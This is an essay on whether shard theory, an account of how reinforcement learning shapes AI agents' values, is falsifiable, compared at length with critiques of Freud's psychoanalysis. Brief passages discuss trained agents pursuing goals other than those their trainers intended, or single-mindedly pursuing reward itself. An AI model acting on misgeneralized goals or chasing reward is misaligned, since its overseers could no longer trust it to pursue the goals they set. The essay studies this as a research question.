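Shard theory's claims were spread across many long posts until December 2022, when Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, condensed them into nine theses and gave his doubts about each. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting the group's beliefs in a few places. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion from March 2026, still starts from his list.

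One can ask of each thesis what would contradict it, and whether its wording is definite enough for the contradiction to count.

| Thesis | An observation that would contradict it | Definite enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well modeled as made of shards | One goal guides an agent in the same way in every situation, or its circuits are too entangled to separate | No. Nobody has a procedure for finding a shard |
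| 2. Shards generally concern things in the agent's world model, not raw sensations or reward | Most of an agent's motives concern sensations or reward | Partly. "Generally" allows an unstated number of exceptions |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped | A shard regularly favors a tactic that the agent has never tried | Partly. There is no rule for combining bids |
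| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues | Agents trained on many tasks go on pursuing reward itself in new situations | Largely yes |
| 5. Shards that plan will take control | A capable agent keeps its conflicting reflexes for good | No. There is no date by which they should have taken control |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the learner's architecture | The order of experiences makes no difference, or two architectures with the same training acquire different values | Yes, once someone says how to compare values |
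| 7. Trainers can reliably shape values through the schedule of rewards | The same schedule gives different values from one run to the next | Yes for a particular schedule, no for the claim that some schedule works |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for AI alignment | Trainers who understand shards still can't get the values they want | No. It is mostly advice about research |
| 9. Shard theory is a good model of how people form values | Genes specify many particular values | Yes, through the assumptions about the brain |

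The problem with the first thesis also affects every other thesis that mentions shards. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He couldn't say how he would find one in a neural network, or in himself. Turner later joked about this in an April Fools' post, *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*, where he reports that he downloaded a language model and found exactly forty-six shards. These were the files that the model was stored in, which engineers also call shards.

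The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge tried to supply what was missing in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022). His best guess is that a shard is a loosely connected part of the network that carries out one behavior that reward has strengthened. On this account, several of these circuits become active when the situation resembles those in which they led to reward, and they compete over what the agent does. Millidge describes two ways this could be false. First, each reward might slightly adjust the whole network, making it one big circuit that can't be divided into meaningful parts. Second, the network might use most of its computation to interpret the input. It would determine which past situation the present one resembles and then produce only the action that fits, so the competition would be between interpretations rather than actions.

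Researchers can look inside networks to see which picture is right, and Millidge thought the evidence so far was mixed. Inception V1, an image classifier, looks more like one big circuit because its curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and each depends on many others. In transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, researchers had isolated some circuits that are more independent and do particular jobs. But Millidge knew of almost no studies of reasonably large networks trained by reinforcement learning, the kind that matters here.

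Millidge's version of the thesis does rule something out, but he describes the circuits only as "relatively" independent, so two people could look at the same network and disagree about whether it fits the description. He also offered this version as a guess about what Pope and Turner meant, so they could drop it without giving up anything they had said themselves.

Shard theory's fourth thesis is more clearly open to refutation. It is uncontroversial that training can produce an agent that pursues something other than reward, but Turner expects this to happen so regularly that it is a mistake to think of a trained agent as maximizing reward. Chan disagrees. In a single game, collecting coins may always bring reward, so an agent that pursues coins does as well as one that pursues reward. But as trainers add more kinds of tasks, fewer other goals reliably bring reward in all of them, so Chan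 expects training to favor systems that pursue reward itself.

In the discussion below Chan's list, Turner gave a roughly 2 to 5 percent chance that agents will end up making decisions mainly on the basis of something very close to reward. If they do, anyone who gave that outcome an even chance will have forecast better than Turner, having assigned it 10 to 25 times the probability he did. Freud never made forecasts that could be scored this way. Turner also gave about a 60 percent chance to a weaker outcome, in which agents care at least somewhat about reward for its own sake, but that estimate commits him to much less. Nobody has derived either number from the nine theses, and another shard theorist could choose different ones.

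The fifth thesis is much harder to contradict. In Chan's example, a shard for being healthy steers him away from a candy store, so reward doesn't strengthen his candy-shard, which over time loses influence to the shard that planned the detour. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a comparison of the nine theses with psychology and neuroscience, points out that people wouldn't need to go on diets if planning were certain to win, and that addiction often overwhelms planning. But the thesis gives no time by which planning shards must take over, so its defenders can say that the dieter's planning shards haven't taken over yet.

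One participant in the 2026 discussion had objected to shard theory by citing the takeover, arguing that a mind of many shards wouldn't stay that way for long. After finding the takeover on Chan's list of the theory's own claims, the participant wondered whether the theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage. The problem is similar to the one Popper raised with his examples of a man who drowns a child and a man who rescues one. Shard theory fits both someone torn between candy and health, under its first thesis, and someone whose plan for health won out years ago, under its fifth.

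Theses 6 and 7 are more definite, and Chan already had some evidence on them from small networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks add by using waves of different frequencies. A small transformer used between three and five frequencies, while a simpler type of network with about as many adjustable numbers used up to fifty, so architecture made a large difference. Runs with the same architecture and data also settled on different frequencies when they started from different random numbers. These results suggest that training alone may not be enough to control what a network learns, though nobody has shown that what a network values varies in the same way as its method of adding.

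*shard theory is it true for humans* offers dogs as a counterexample to the sixth thesis, since a dog raised with the same experiences as a person would still have different values. This is weaker evidence than Chan's, because the thesis is about learners that get the same training, and dogs also differ from people in what they find rewarding.

In the eighth thesis, goal misgeneralization means that a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a different goal from the one its trainers meant the reward to teach. Pope and Turner don't deny that this happens, and the fourth thesis suggests it will be common. They hope that trainers who understand how shards form can use it to produce good values even from an imperfect reward. A failed attempt wouldn't refute this hope, because the trainers might not have understood shards well enough.

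### An example with juice

Chan also found that shard theory doesn't specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these details.

Leon Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, describes one possible rule. The active shards work largely independently, and each adds to the scores of the actions it favors. The network adds up the scores for each action and turns the totals into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results. If there are only two actions and the first leads the second by x points, the probability of the first is

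1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The lead x is also called the log-odds.

Suppose a baby can either reach for juice or turn to an adult. With no bottle in view and the adult silent, the log-odds of reaching for juice are 0, so she reaches for it half the time. A bottle in view adds 2, which raises that to 88 percent. If the adult speaks and there is no bottle, the log-odds are −1, and she reaches 27 percent of the time. Nobody has yet watched her with both a bottle in view and the adult speaking. If the influences add, the log-odds should be 2 − 1 = +1, and she should reach for the juice 73 percent of the time.

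Different rules for combining influences give different predictions. A reader of Pope and Turner's post noticed that it closely resembled an account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in which brain regions send competing bids for actions and the strongest bid wins. If only the stronger influence counted in the baby's brain, the bottle's influence would win and she would still reach for the juice 88 percent of the time.

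Suppose that over a few hundred trials she reaches for it only 20 percent of the time. That refutes both the additive version and the strongest-bid version. A shard theorist can still reply that she has another shard, which becomes active only when an adult speaks and a bottle is in view, and which contributes about −2.4. This fits the result, since 2 − 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and log-odds of −1.4 correspond to a probability of about 20 percent. But with a different contribution from the extra shard, the theorist could have fitted 5 percent or 95 percent equally well. There are four situations, and the theorist now has four numbers to adjust: one each for the baseline, the bottle, the adult and the combination. Without the extra shard, three numbers had to account for all four situations, so the prediction for the fourth could be wrong.

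The difference grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten cues, each present or absent, make 1,024 (2^10) situations. The additive version has to account for all of them with eleven numbers. If the theorist may add a shard for every combination, there are 1,024 numbers, and the theorist can choose them to fit whatever the baby does in those situations.

Garrett Baker (2022) saw this difficulty early, in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*. He liked shard theory but complained that it had no way to quantify its concepts, which made any particular explanation hard to prove wrong. In his example, a shard that likes doughnuts gets 10 bids when there is a doughnut in the room and 5 when there is one next door. With doughnuts in both places, it might get 15 bids if they add, or 50 if they multiply. Baker didn't know which was right, or whether a second doughnut in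 the same room should count for less than the first, and he wanted experiments to decide.

When a reader asked what the theory predicted, Baker described two results that would disprove a proposed set of shards. Researchers might find no consistent rule from situations to bids that predicts what the agent does, or they might find one that works only because it lists the agent's move in every situation. The baby with 1,024 shards is an example of the second result. By this standard, a shard explanation has to be shorter than a list of the behavior it explains, which is a reasonable requirement that a theorist can fail to meet.

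Adding a new shard for the combination needn't be an ad hoc rescue, either. Perhaps the baby's father usually speaks to her just before he hands her the bottle, so turning to him has been the quickest way to get juice. If so, a baby whose father leaves the bottle on the table and talks about other things shouldn't turn to him in the same way. Someone could check this, so a new test would replace the one lost by adding the shard. But the new explanation is testable only if the theorist commits to a history of reward that other people can investigate.

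Baker got a harder question in the same exchange: what stops someone from saying of any behavior that a shard bid for it? The questioner suggested that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted and to pursue their goals efficiently, and Baker said this was basically right. This does rule something out, because a farsighted doughnut-shard wouldn't bid for throwing the doughnuts away. But Pope and Turner think most shards pursue goals only as a thermostat does. If a shard may also be a stupid reflex, Baker's answer no longer stops someone from attributing any behavior to a shard.

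### Whether it is a theory yet

Lang's own complaint is about the definition of a shard as a set of computations that helped to steer toward reward in the past. When reward arrives, a learning algorithm may also strengthen some useless action that the agent took shortly before. That action never helped, so by definition it doesn't belong to any shard, and finding such actions in a network can't count against the theory. Lang couldn't extract a falsifiable prediction about trained agents from the definition, and remarks that "Definitions do not constitute theorems." Lang agrees that the definition predicts that whatever comes before reward will become more likely, but finds this close to a tautology, since reinforcement learning algorithms work that way by design.

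He also notices that the same sentence makes a real claim about people, because nobody knows for certain that human brains learn as these algorithms do. The claim that reward builds shards could well be false of people, but researchers can't access a person's history of rewards. They have the whole history for an artificial network, but part of the claim is true of networks because of how engineers wrote the program. The rest could still be false. The strengthened computations might not form separable groups, different situations might not activate different groups, or the groups' influences might not combine in any regular way.

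Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, wrote more bluntly that he felt frustrated whenever shard theory came up because it is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". Taken literally, it seemed to him to repeat what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is just a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He thought this was a pity because the idea of shards might help with the more interesting question of how rules of thumb combine into something that pursues goals. For instance, a person may start out caring about other people's welfare in certain situations and end up a utilitarian who tries to maximize it everywhere.

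A more sympathetic commenter thought that shard theory improved on two older pictures, the bag of heuristics and the single rational agent, but left a large gap between them. In the theory, an AI system starts with simple shards, such as one that makes it go to a diamond whenever one is nearby, and ends with shards that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. People had always expected an AI system to begin as a crude collection of heuristics and become a rational agent, without knowing how. The commenter thought shard theory left the same mystery on a smaller scale, in how the shards inside the system develop.

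Shard theory doesn't say when or how simple shards begin to negotiate. This gap matters for falsifiability because a shard theorist can place an agent at any stage of the change to fit its behavior. If the agent wavers between diamonds and something else, the theorist can say its shards are still simple, and if it divides its time sensibly between them, the theorist can say they have begun to negotiate. Only an account of when and how the change happens would let someone predict which behavior to expect.

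Turner accepted that there was a substantial gap. He said he had unpublished models and had been trying to write out, step by step, how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect. He denied that he was merely repeating the default view. He understood other people's "heuristics" to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he meant rules that build on one another until they add up to intelligence. He had also written about Ngo's question once, in some detail. He hadn't written more because he was burned out. Some readers had told him that everyone already knew this, or that they had invented it long ago, and he felt that they hadn't understood it. He also hadn't yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards for different situations, so further theory seemed less important to him than experiments.

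The complaints that shard theory isn't even a hypothesis and that everyone already knew it are hard to reconcile, so at least one must be too strong. One commenter held that nearly everything true in shard theory had appeared before, mostly in work that treats the brain as a predicting machine or the mind as a group of agents. If so, evidence for those claims supports the older theories just as much, so it can't show that Pope and Turner's version is the right one.

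The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis was used to theories that state a falsifiable generalization early on, in a sentence or a diagram, and he couldn't find one in the posts. He concluded that Pope and Turner were mostly developing a language in which someone might later state a theory, and suggested that critics and defenders were expecting the wrong thing. He compared this language to the notations that Donald Rubin and Judea Pearl developed for questions of cause and effect. Researchers can use either notation to write down exactly what it means to claim that smoking causes cancer, and so what would contradict the claim, but the notation doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Anthis also thought that replacing "shard" with "value" in Pope and Turner's main post would lose very little.

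Turner granted much of this. He said that calling the present version a theory "may have been a mistake", and that it wasn't yet ready to make precise predictions. But he thought it made some informal ones. If an agent is trained on mazes where it starts on the left and the red exit is somewhere in the right half, Turner expects it to learn two tendencies, one to go right and one to go to red things. This differs from learning the single goal of reaching the exit, which would lead the agent to search for the exit in any maze. In a new maze, Turner's agent should head right if nothing is red and head for a red square if it can see one, and it should do both competently.

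This is a better prediction than anything in the juice example, because Turner derives the two tendencies from the training history before seeing the agent act. If the agent wandered aimlessly whenever there was no exit to find, he would be wrong. He doesn't say how strongly the pull to the right would compete with a red square on the left, and for that he would need a rule for combining bids.

Another researcher told Turner that as long as he used words like "motivations" without defining them, nobody could tell whether his claims conflicted with anyone else's. The researcher asked whether a shard was a policy, a set of preferences restricted to one context, or something else. Turner replied that his hypothesis did consist partly of intuitions that were hard to spell out, but that other people could still grade his predictions. He had made some about a maze-solving network before seeing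 how it behaved in new mazes.

He is right that a clear prediction can fail even if the reasoning behind it is unclear. A weather forecaster who can't explain her method still has a track record. But the record is hers, and if she does badly, another forecaster from the same school can say he would have predicted something different. Freud couldn't blame his own intuition when the woman accused her lover, because anyone who read his paranoia hypothesis could work out that the persecutor should be of the patient's own sex. Likewise, a failed prediction counts against shard theory only if more than one shard theorist could have derived it from what they have published.

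In the same exchange, Turner made Popper's complaint about the way many alignment researchers describe a trained agent, as maximizing some reward function. He objected that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, whatever the agent has done. His target was a version in which training gives the agent a goal picked at random from all the goals that fit its behavior in training. Most of those goals would lead to very strange behavior outside training, so this version gives a low probability to what trained networks do. If Turner is right, shard theory's main rival is at least as loose as shard theory, much as Adler's theory was no more definite than Freud's, and even an informal expectation stated in advance can do better.

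### Vagueness in a young theory

Popper objected to treating vague theories as if observations had already confirmed them, but not to theories starting out vague. Pope and Turner mostly avoid doing this, and they present the juice example as speculation. Turner also told a stranger on a forum what would make him give up the argument. Popper thought psychoanalysts had never discussed such criteria, even among themselves.

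Shard theory's newness excuses its vagueness only while someone is making it more exact. Turner said that his experiments had brought him closer to a definition in terms of what happens inside a network, but the 2026 discussion still relies on Chan's 2022 summary. One participant in that discussion thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well and is right that they don't maximize anything or treat reward as their goal. But the participant also thinks the theory allows later systems to do both, and that greater intelligence and more reflection will likely lead them to. On that reading, the fourth thesis holds until systems become smart enough, and nobody has said how smart that is. A future system that single-mindedly pursued reward would then not refute shard theory, although people worried about AI would most like a theory to rule out or predict such a system.

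Testing shard theory by experiment still requires a definition of a shard. After the work on the maze-solving network, Turner wrote that he and his colleagues had looked for shards and, he thought, found them. Popper would have asked what result would have led them to conclude that there were none. They could have answered with Millidge's one big circuit, or with Baker's list of moves that is no shorter than the behavior, but only if they had decided beforehand how separate the circuits had to be, or how short the list.

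## Case reports and Freud's treatment of contrary evidence

Freud based most of his claims on case reports, in which a clinician describes one patient's troubles and treatment in detail. He ran no experiments or surveys. He wrote at length about patients who seemed to contradict him, so readers can see how he responded.

A case report can show that something is possible. It can also contradict a claim that allows no exceptions, and Freud at first thought the case of the woman who accused her lover did this. Case reports are much weaker evidence about causes. Lilienfeld, Lynn and Ammirati (2015), in *Science versus Pseudoscience*, point out that a therapy that works should lead to at least some reports of patients who improved, but that such reports almost never show that the therapy caused the improvement. A patient may improve because she expects to, because the disorder passes on its own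 or because she grows up. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so most will feel somewhat better a few months later whatever the therapist does.

A single case is more convincing if someone can check it by other means. In *There is no place for the psychoanalytic case report*, a debate with the psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy, the biologist Lewis Wolpert opposed publishing psychoanalytic case reports in a medical journal. In one of his contrasting examples, a sleep laboratory confirmed a patient's sleep disorder, and the patient improved with drugs and a device that supplies air through the nose. The laboratory's recordings didn't depend on what the patient's doctor believed, whereas Freud mostly had only what his patients told him and his own interpretation of it.

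### Dreams that contradict the theory

In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Freud (1900) claims that every dream fulfills a wish. He acknowledges that many dreams are unpleasant, and cites Sarah Weed and Florence Hallam, who found that 58 percent of their own dreams were disagreeable and only 28.6 percent were positively pleasant. He replies that his theory concerns the thoughts behind a dream (its "latent content"), not the events the dreamer remembers. In his account, one force in the mind forms a wish and another censors it, so the wish can appear only in disguise. This reply is reasonable, but it means that only an interpretation can show whether a dream fits the theory.

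Freud's patients brought him dreams to prove him wrong. One woman dreamed that she wanted to give a supper but had only smoked salmon in the house. The shops were closed and the telephone was out of order, so she had to give up the idea. Freud learned that her husband, who liked fuller figures, kept praising a thin friend of hers. The day before the dream, this friend had said she wanted to put on weight and had asked when she would be invited to supper again. Freud concluded that the patient wished not to feed her rival. When he asked why she had dreamed of salmon, she said it was her friend's favorite dish. This is one of his better interpretations because it connects several things the patient told him separately. But he could have used other details of her day if these had led nowhere, so it is hard to say how much the connection proves.

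He dealt differently with a woman he calls the most intelligent of all his dreamers. The day after he explained the theory to her, she told him she had dreamed of traveling with her mother-in-law to the place where they would spend the summer together. Freud knew that she had protested violently against spending the summer this way and had just escaped it by renting a house far away. The dream therefore contradicted his theory. But he reasoned that she wished him to be wrong, so the dream fulfilled her wish after all. He connected this with a more serious disagreement. He had concluded that something important to her illness must have happened at a certain time in her life, and she had denied it because she didn't remember anything like that. Freud writes that they soon saw he was right, but doesn't say what the event was or how they found out.

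The wish that Freud be wrong can explain any unpleasant dream, as long as the dreamer knows his theory. Freud used this explanation again for a lawyer, an old schoolmate, who heard him lecture and then dreamed of losing all his cases. Freud had been top of the class for eight years and the lawyer somewhere in the middle, so Freud supposed, without any analysis, that his friend wanted to see him make a fool of himself for once. He explained other "counter-wish-dreams", as he called them, in a way that also covers dreamers who have never heard of him: some people take pleasure in humiliation, so a painful dream gives them what they want.

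Freud also wrote that he could count on a patient having a counter-wish dream once he had explained the theory to her, and that he expected many of his readers to have one too. This prediction could have failed, but it wasn't very risky. If a patient's dreams are disagreeable as often as Weed and Hallam's (58 percent), and one dream doesn't affect the next, the chance that at least one of her next three is disagreeable is 1 − 0.42^3, or about 93 percent, even if she has no feelings about Freud. To support his explanation, he would have needed to show that patients have more disagreeable dreams after hearing the theory than before.

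In 1920, Freud accepted an exception to his theory that dreams fulfill wishes. He conceded that it didn't explain the repeated dreams people have of an accident or a battle that traumatized them. So evidence could change his mind about dreams, at least once. By 1933 he was describing a dream as an attempt to fulfill a wish, which allows for attempts that fail, but he didn't say how often to expect failure.

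### Little Hans

In 1909, Freud published the case of a boy he called Little Hans. Hans, whose real name was Herbert Graf, was afraid to go out because he thought a horse might bite him. His father, an admirer of Freud, talked with him about the fear and reported the conversations to Freud. According to Simply Psychology's *Little Hans*, Freud saw the boy on March 30, 1908, when Hans was nearly five, and most of the evidence comes from the father's letters.

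Freud concluded that the horse stood for the father. In Freud's account, Hans wanted his mother to himself, wished his father out of the way and feared that his father would punish him for it. By fearing horses instead, Hans could go on loving his father, and he could avoid horses by staying at home. Hans had said that the black around horses' mouths and what they wore in front of their eyes especially bothered him. Freud suggested to him that these represented his father's moustache and glasses.

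Hans had given a different explanation, saying that his phobia began when he saw a horse pulling a bus fall down and kick its legs. His mother, who had been with him, confirmed this. Drawing on this account, the psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe and the psychologist Stanley Rachman argue instead in *Psychoanalytic 'Evidence'* (1960) that Hans learned his fear by association. A harmless thing can become frightening if it is present when a person gets a bad scare, and the fear may spread to similar things. Hans had already had some minor scares connected with horses, such as hearing a man warn his daughter that a white horse would bite. After the accident, he was most afraid of horses that pulled heavy loads or looked as if they might fall, as one would expect if the accident had caused the fear.

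Freud knew about the accident but thought it had only triggered the phobia. He had some reason to look further. Before Hans mentioned horses, he had woken in tears from a dream that his mother was gone, and had cried on a walk with his nursemaid and wanted to go home to his mother. Many children in Vienna must also have seen horses fall without becoming afraid to go out. Wolpe and Rachman can answer that the earlier scares made Hans more vulnerable, but they picked these out of Freud's report after they knew Hans had developed the phobia, much as Freud picked out the moustache.

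Their account has the advantage that researchers can test it on other children, by finding out whether those who have had a fright with an animal are more likely to develop a phobia of it. It also doesn't assume that Hans had a hidden hatred of his father. Freud needed evidence of that hatred, and much of what he had came from conversations in which the adults already believed in it. The father asked Hans whether he had thought of his daddy when the horse fell down, and Hans answered that perhaps he had. When Freud met Hans, he told him he had known long before Hans was born that a little boy would come who loved his mother so much that he would be afraid of his father, and on the way home Hans asked his father whether the professor talked to God.

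Freud admitted that the adults had to tell Hans many things he couldn't say himself, and that this made the case less valuable as evidence. He answered that psychoanalysis is a treatment and not an impartial investigation. That excuses how he and the father talked to a frightened child, but the conversations still can't show what Hans would have said without the adults' prompting. The psychoanalyst Harold Blum, who had access to later interviews with both father and son, reports in *Little Hans* (2007) that the interviews modify the original account and raise questions about its conclusions.

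### "Heads I win, tails you lose"

A construction, in Freud's sense, is a piece of the patient's forgotten early life that the analyst works out and describes to the patient. For example, the analyst may tell a man that he thought of himself as his mother's sole owner until a second baby arrived, and that his feelings for her were never the same again. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) answers a well-known scientist who had complained that analysts treat their patients on the principle of "Heads I win, tails you lose". On this principle, the analyst is right even when the patient disagrees, because the disagreement is dismissed as resistance.

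Freud denies that analysts work this way. He says that a patient's "yes" is worth little by itself, because it may be sincere or may be a convenient way to avoid going deeper. A "no" may express resistance, but usually shows only that the construction is incomplete. He relies instead on indirect responses, such as new memories that extend the construction, a revealing slip of the tongue, or the patient's remark that he would never have thought of that. Freud says that a wrong construction leaves the patient unaffected. He treats a construction as only a conjecture until something further develops, and says that the analyst should admit the mistake if nothing does.

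This is a better answer than Freud's reputation would suggest. He treats a patient's agreement and disagreement alike as weak evidence, and he names a result that counts against the analyst. Whether his answer works depends on how often patients respond indirectly to false constructions. Suppose a relevant memory or slip follows 90 percent of true constructions but also 60 percent of false ones. Then each such response favors the construction by a factor of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The second figure could easily be that high, because an analyst listens to a patient for hours, decides for himself what is relevant, and sets no deadline for the confirmation. According to Freud, even a patient's getting worse may confirm a construction, if the patient is the kind who reacts badly to progress.

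Someone could estimate the second figure by giving judges transcripts of patients' responses to constructions, together with constructions made for other patients, and asking the judges to match them. Freud offers his clinical experience instead. He says that the danger of leading patients astray by suggestion is enormously exaggerated and that such an abuse has never occurred in his practice. In the same paper, he concedes that many patients never recover the memory and only become convinced that the construction is true, which he says has the same therapeutic effect. But suggestion can also produce conviction, so a patient who is convinced and feels better may have been told something false.

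### Suggestion and the argument from cure

Grünbaum (1988), in *The Role of the Case Study Method in the Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, argues that the analyst's influence contaminates what patients say, a problem central to his case against Freud. Patients often come to depend on their analyst and want to please him, and he can show which answers he hopes for through a question or a moment's interest. This can happen even when both are honest. In 1962 the psychoanalyst Judd Marmor observed that patients of every school produce data that support their own analyst's theory. If Freud's patients remember Oedipal wishes and Adler's remember feeling inferior, we can't use those memories to decide between the two theories.

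Freud recognized this danger and addressed it in a 1917 lecture. He argued that a patient will overcome his conflicts only if what the analyst tells him matches something real in him. Grünbaum reconstructs the reply as an argument with two main premises: a neurosis goes away for good only if the patient gains true insight into its unconscious cause, and only psychoanalysis can provide that insight. So if patients make a lasting recovery in analysis, the interpretations they accepted must have been at least mostly true. Suggestion might relieve a symptom for a while, but another would take its place.

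The conclusion follows from the premises, so if the premises were true, Freud could have used every lasting cure to show that his interpretations were right. But a single patient who recovers for good without insight refutes the first premise. Freud himself wrote in 1926 that patients who recover through analysis could usually have recovered on their own in favorable circumstances, though more slowly and less reliably. If so, a patient's recovery doesn't show that anything her analyst told her was true.

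Freud could have made a weaker claim, that true insight makes recovery more likely. Then he would have needed to know how many similar people recover without analysis. The psychologist Hans Eysenck, who thought analysts had completely ignored this question, estimated in 1952 that about two thirds of neurotic patients improve within two years without psychotherapy. Later reviewers put the figure lower, and his comparison groups weren't very similar. But even if analysis works better than no treatment, patients also recover with therapists whose explanations contradict Freud's, or who, like Wolpe, don't interpret unconscious wishes at all. If these recoveries last, people can get well without Freudian insight.

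Hans recovered within a few months. When he visited Freud at nineteen, he was healthy and remembered nothing of the treatment. Freud could say that Hans no longer needed the insight once it had cured him. But Hans would also have been healthy at nineteen if he had simply outgrown his fear of horses.

Grünbaum also argues that uncontaminated reports wouldn't be enough. In Freud's method of free association, a patient starts from a symptom or a dream and says whatever comes to mind. Freud took the memories that emerged to be its cause. But suppose a woman who is afraid of elevators starts from her fear and correctly remembers being shut in a cupboard at the age of four. The memory may have come up only because cupboards resemble elevators. Showing that the cupboard caused her fear would require knowing whether people shut in cupboards as children are afraid of elevators more often than other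 people are.

### Claiming a test that never took place

Frank Cioffi, a philosopher who wrote about Freud for several decades, thought Popper and Grünbaum were both asking the wrong question. In *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?*, published by Butterflies and Wheels, he gives astrology as another example of a theory that is testable but not scientific. Scientists have often held on to a theory despite contrary evidence and turned out to be right. Cioffi's main charge is that Freud claimed to have tested theories that either couldn't be tested or hadn't been.

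Cioffi illustrates the fault with a story about J. Edgar Hoover, the first director of the FBI. Hoover is supposed to have prepared two verdicts before he received reports on a suspect's telephone calls. If the suspect said something incriminating, he was a subversive, and if he didn't, he was a cunning subversive. The second man could still have been a subversive, because some subversives are careful on the telephone. But in an interview with Simply Charly, Cioffi says Hoover should have had a third verdict, "yet to be decided". He thinks Adler made the same mistake when he counted the child he had explained away as one more success.

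By this standard, the mother-in-law dream is a clear example. Freud could fairly have said that the dream didn't refute him, since the patient might have wanted him to be wrong. He went further and counted it as a wish fulfillment.

Cioffi also objected to the argument from cure. He thought a successful treatment could no more make an untestable theory testable than the cures at Lourdes could confirm the doctrine of the Immaculate Conception. This objection goes too far against the version Grünbaum discusses, because Freud connected cure with true insight, which implies a prediction about who will recover. It is a fair objection to any analyst who treats cures as evidence without defending that connection.

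One reply to Cioffi is that a theory's merits don't depend on its author's conduct. Grünbaum told him that even if all psychoanalysts were dishonest, other people could still test their theory. That is true, but Cioffi answers that testing a theory takes work, and that people need some reason to think it might be true before they begin. For Freud's theory, the reason was largely his own reports of what he had found. Jupp (1977) didn't want to side with Freud, but argued in *Freud and Pseudo-science* that the most damaging of Cioffi's objections, as stated in 1970, were unfounded. Jupp cites a study that compared what parents reported while raising their children with what they remembered some three years later. Their memories were often wrong, above all about weaning, toilet training and thumb sucking. So asking a patient's parents isn't a reliable way to check an analyst's claims about infancy.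 An analyst who doesn't ask them isn't necessarily avoiding a test, but he has no grounds for saying that his claims have passed one.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Filip Buekens think Freud's conduct can't be separated so easily from his theory. In *The Epistemic Predicament of a Pseudoscience*, they discuss his habit of explaining critics' doubts as resistance. In a lecture published in 1910, Freud said that psychoanalysis arouses the same resistance in its critics as in patients, and that this resistance easily disguises itself as an intellectual objection. Grünbaum would blame the analyst for this rather than the theory. Boudry and Buekens reply that the theory itself gives analysts a reason to explain doubts this way. If everyone has an unconscious that hides forbidden wishes and fights exposure, we would naturally expect people to reject a theory that exposes those wishes.

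People reject unwelcome truths as well as false theories, so their objections to Freud's theory show very little about whether he was right. A doctor may be right to disbelieve a heavy drinker who angrily denies that he drinks too much, but she can order a blood test, and she should reconsider if it comes back normal. An analyst who infers resistance only from disagreement has nothing similar to check. Even if a critic does have a hidden motive, his argument may still be correct.

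Boudry and Buekens add that Freud could also explain away dreams that fitted his theory too well, by attributing them to the patient's wish to comply with the analyst. He also conceded that nobody can measure how much sexual energy it takes to make a person ill, and that analysts can only infer the amount after the illness has appeared. Boudry and Buekens conclude that no amount of observation can seriously endanger the central claims of psychoanalysis. Freud's concession about traumatic dreams suggests that this is too strong. One of their examples is also doubtful. They say that Hans was cold or hostile to his mother and that Freud explained this as reaction formation, but in much of Freud's report the boy clings to her.

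### Three separate faults

Critics often treat Freud's faults as one, but a theory can have any of them without the others, and they need different remedies.

Popper said that Freud's theory is compatible with every possible observation. The remedy for a theory with this fault is to state in advance what result would count against it. Freud did this in a limited way when he wrote that a false construction leaves the patient unaffected.

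Ad hoc rescue is a different fault from untestability, because a theory needs rescuing only when something it forbids seems to have happened. Freud's claim that every dream fulfills a wish seemed to forbid the dream about the mother-in-law, until he added that the dreamer wished him to be wrong. Once that wish had become a regular part of the theory, such dreams no longer counted against it. This partly answers Grünbaum's complaint that it is incoherent to accuse Freud of both faults, because repeated rescues can make a testable theory untestable. The remedy is to test the added explanation, here by the before-and-after comparison of patients' dreams.

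Finally, the people who hold a theory may produce the data that support it. This can happen even if the theory is falsifiable and nobody has rescued it from contrary evidence. If an analyst writes down in January that his patient will remember a childhood rivalry by June, and then asks about it every week, his prediction may well come true. Recording the prediction in advance doesn't prevent this. The people who collect the evidence must not know which answer the theory favors, or must at least be unable to influence the evidence.

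Shard theorists could commit the first two faults as easily as Freud. Unlike Hans, a small maze-solving network can't learn from its examiners which answer they want, but they still choose which mazes to test and how to describe what they see.

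## Laboratory and brain studies of Freud's hypotheses

In 1934 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig wrote to Freud about his experiments on repression, which compared how well people remembered tasks they had finished and tasks they had failed. Freud replied that psychoanalysis already rested on so many reliable observations that it didn't need experiments, though they could do no harm. Other psychologists disagreed, and over the following decades they tested many of his claims on people who had never been in analysis. An experimenter can choose the measure beforehand, compare groups, and avoid telling participants which answer the theory predicts.

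### Fisher and Greenberg's reviews

The American psychologists Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg reviewed this research in *The Scientific Credibility of Freud's Theories and Therapy* (1977) and again in *Freud Scientifically Reappraised* (1996). According to a synopsis of the later book from the bookseller Powell's, they treated Freud's work as a collection of "mini-theories", so one claim could fail without refuting the others.

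In 1977, Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg found support for Freud's descriptions of the oral and anal characters, for some of his claims about the Oedipus complex in men, and for his claim that women worry more than men about losing love. The evidence went against his theory that dreams mainly contain secret wishes and several of his other claims about women. In 1996, they again concluded that research supported some of his major ideas.

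They also found support for a link between anxiety about homosexuality and delusions of persecution, although Grünbaum thought the evidence had refuted Freud's theory of paranoia. Both could be right, because a few clear exceptions would refute the claim that only people with repressed homosexuality become paranoid, but paranoid patients could still tend to be more anxious about homosexuality than other patients.

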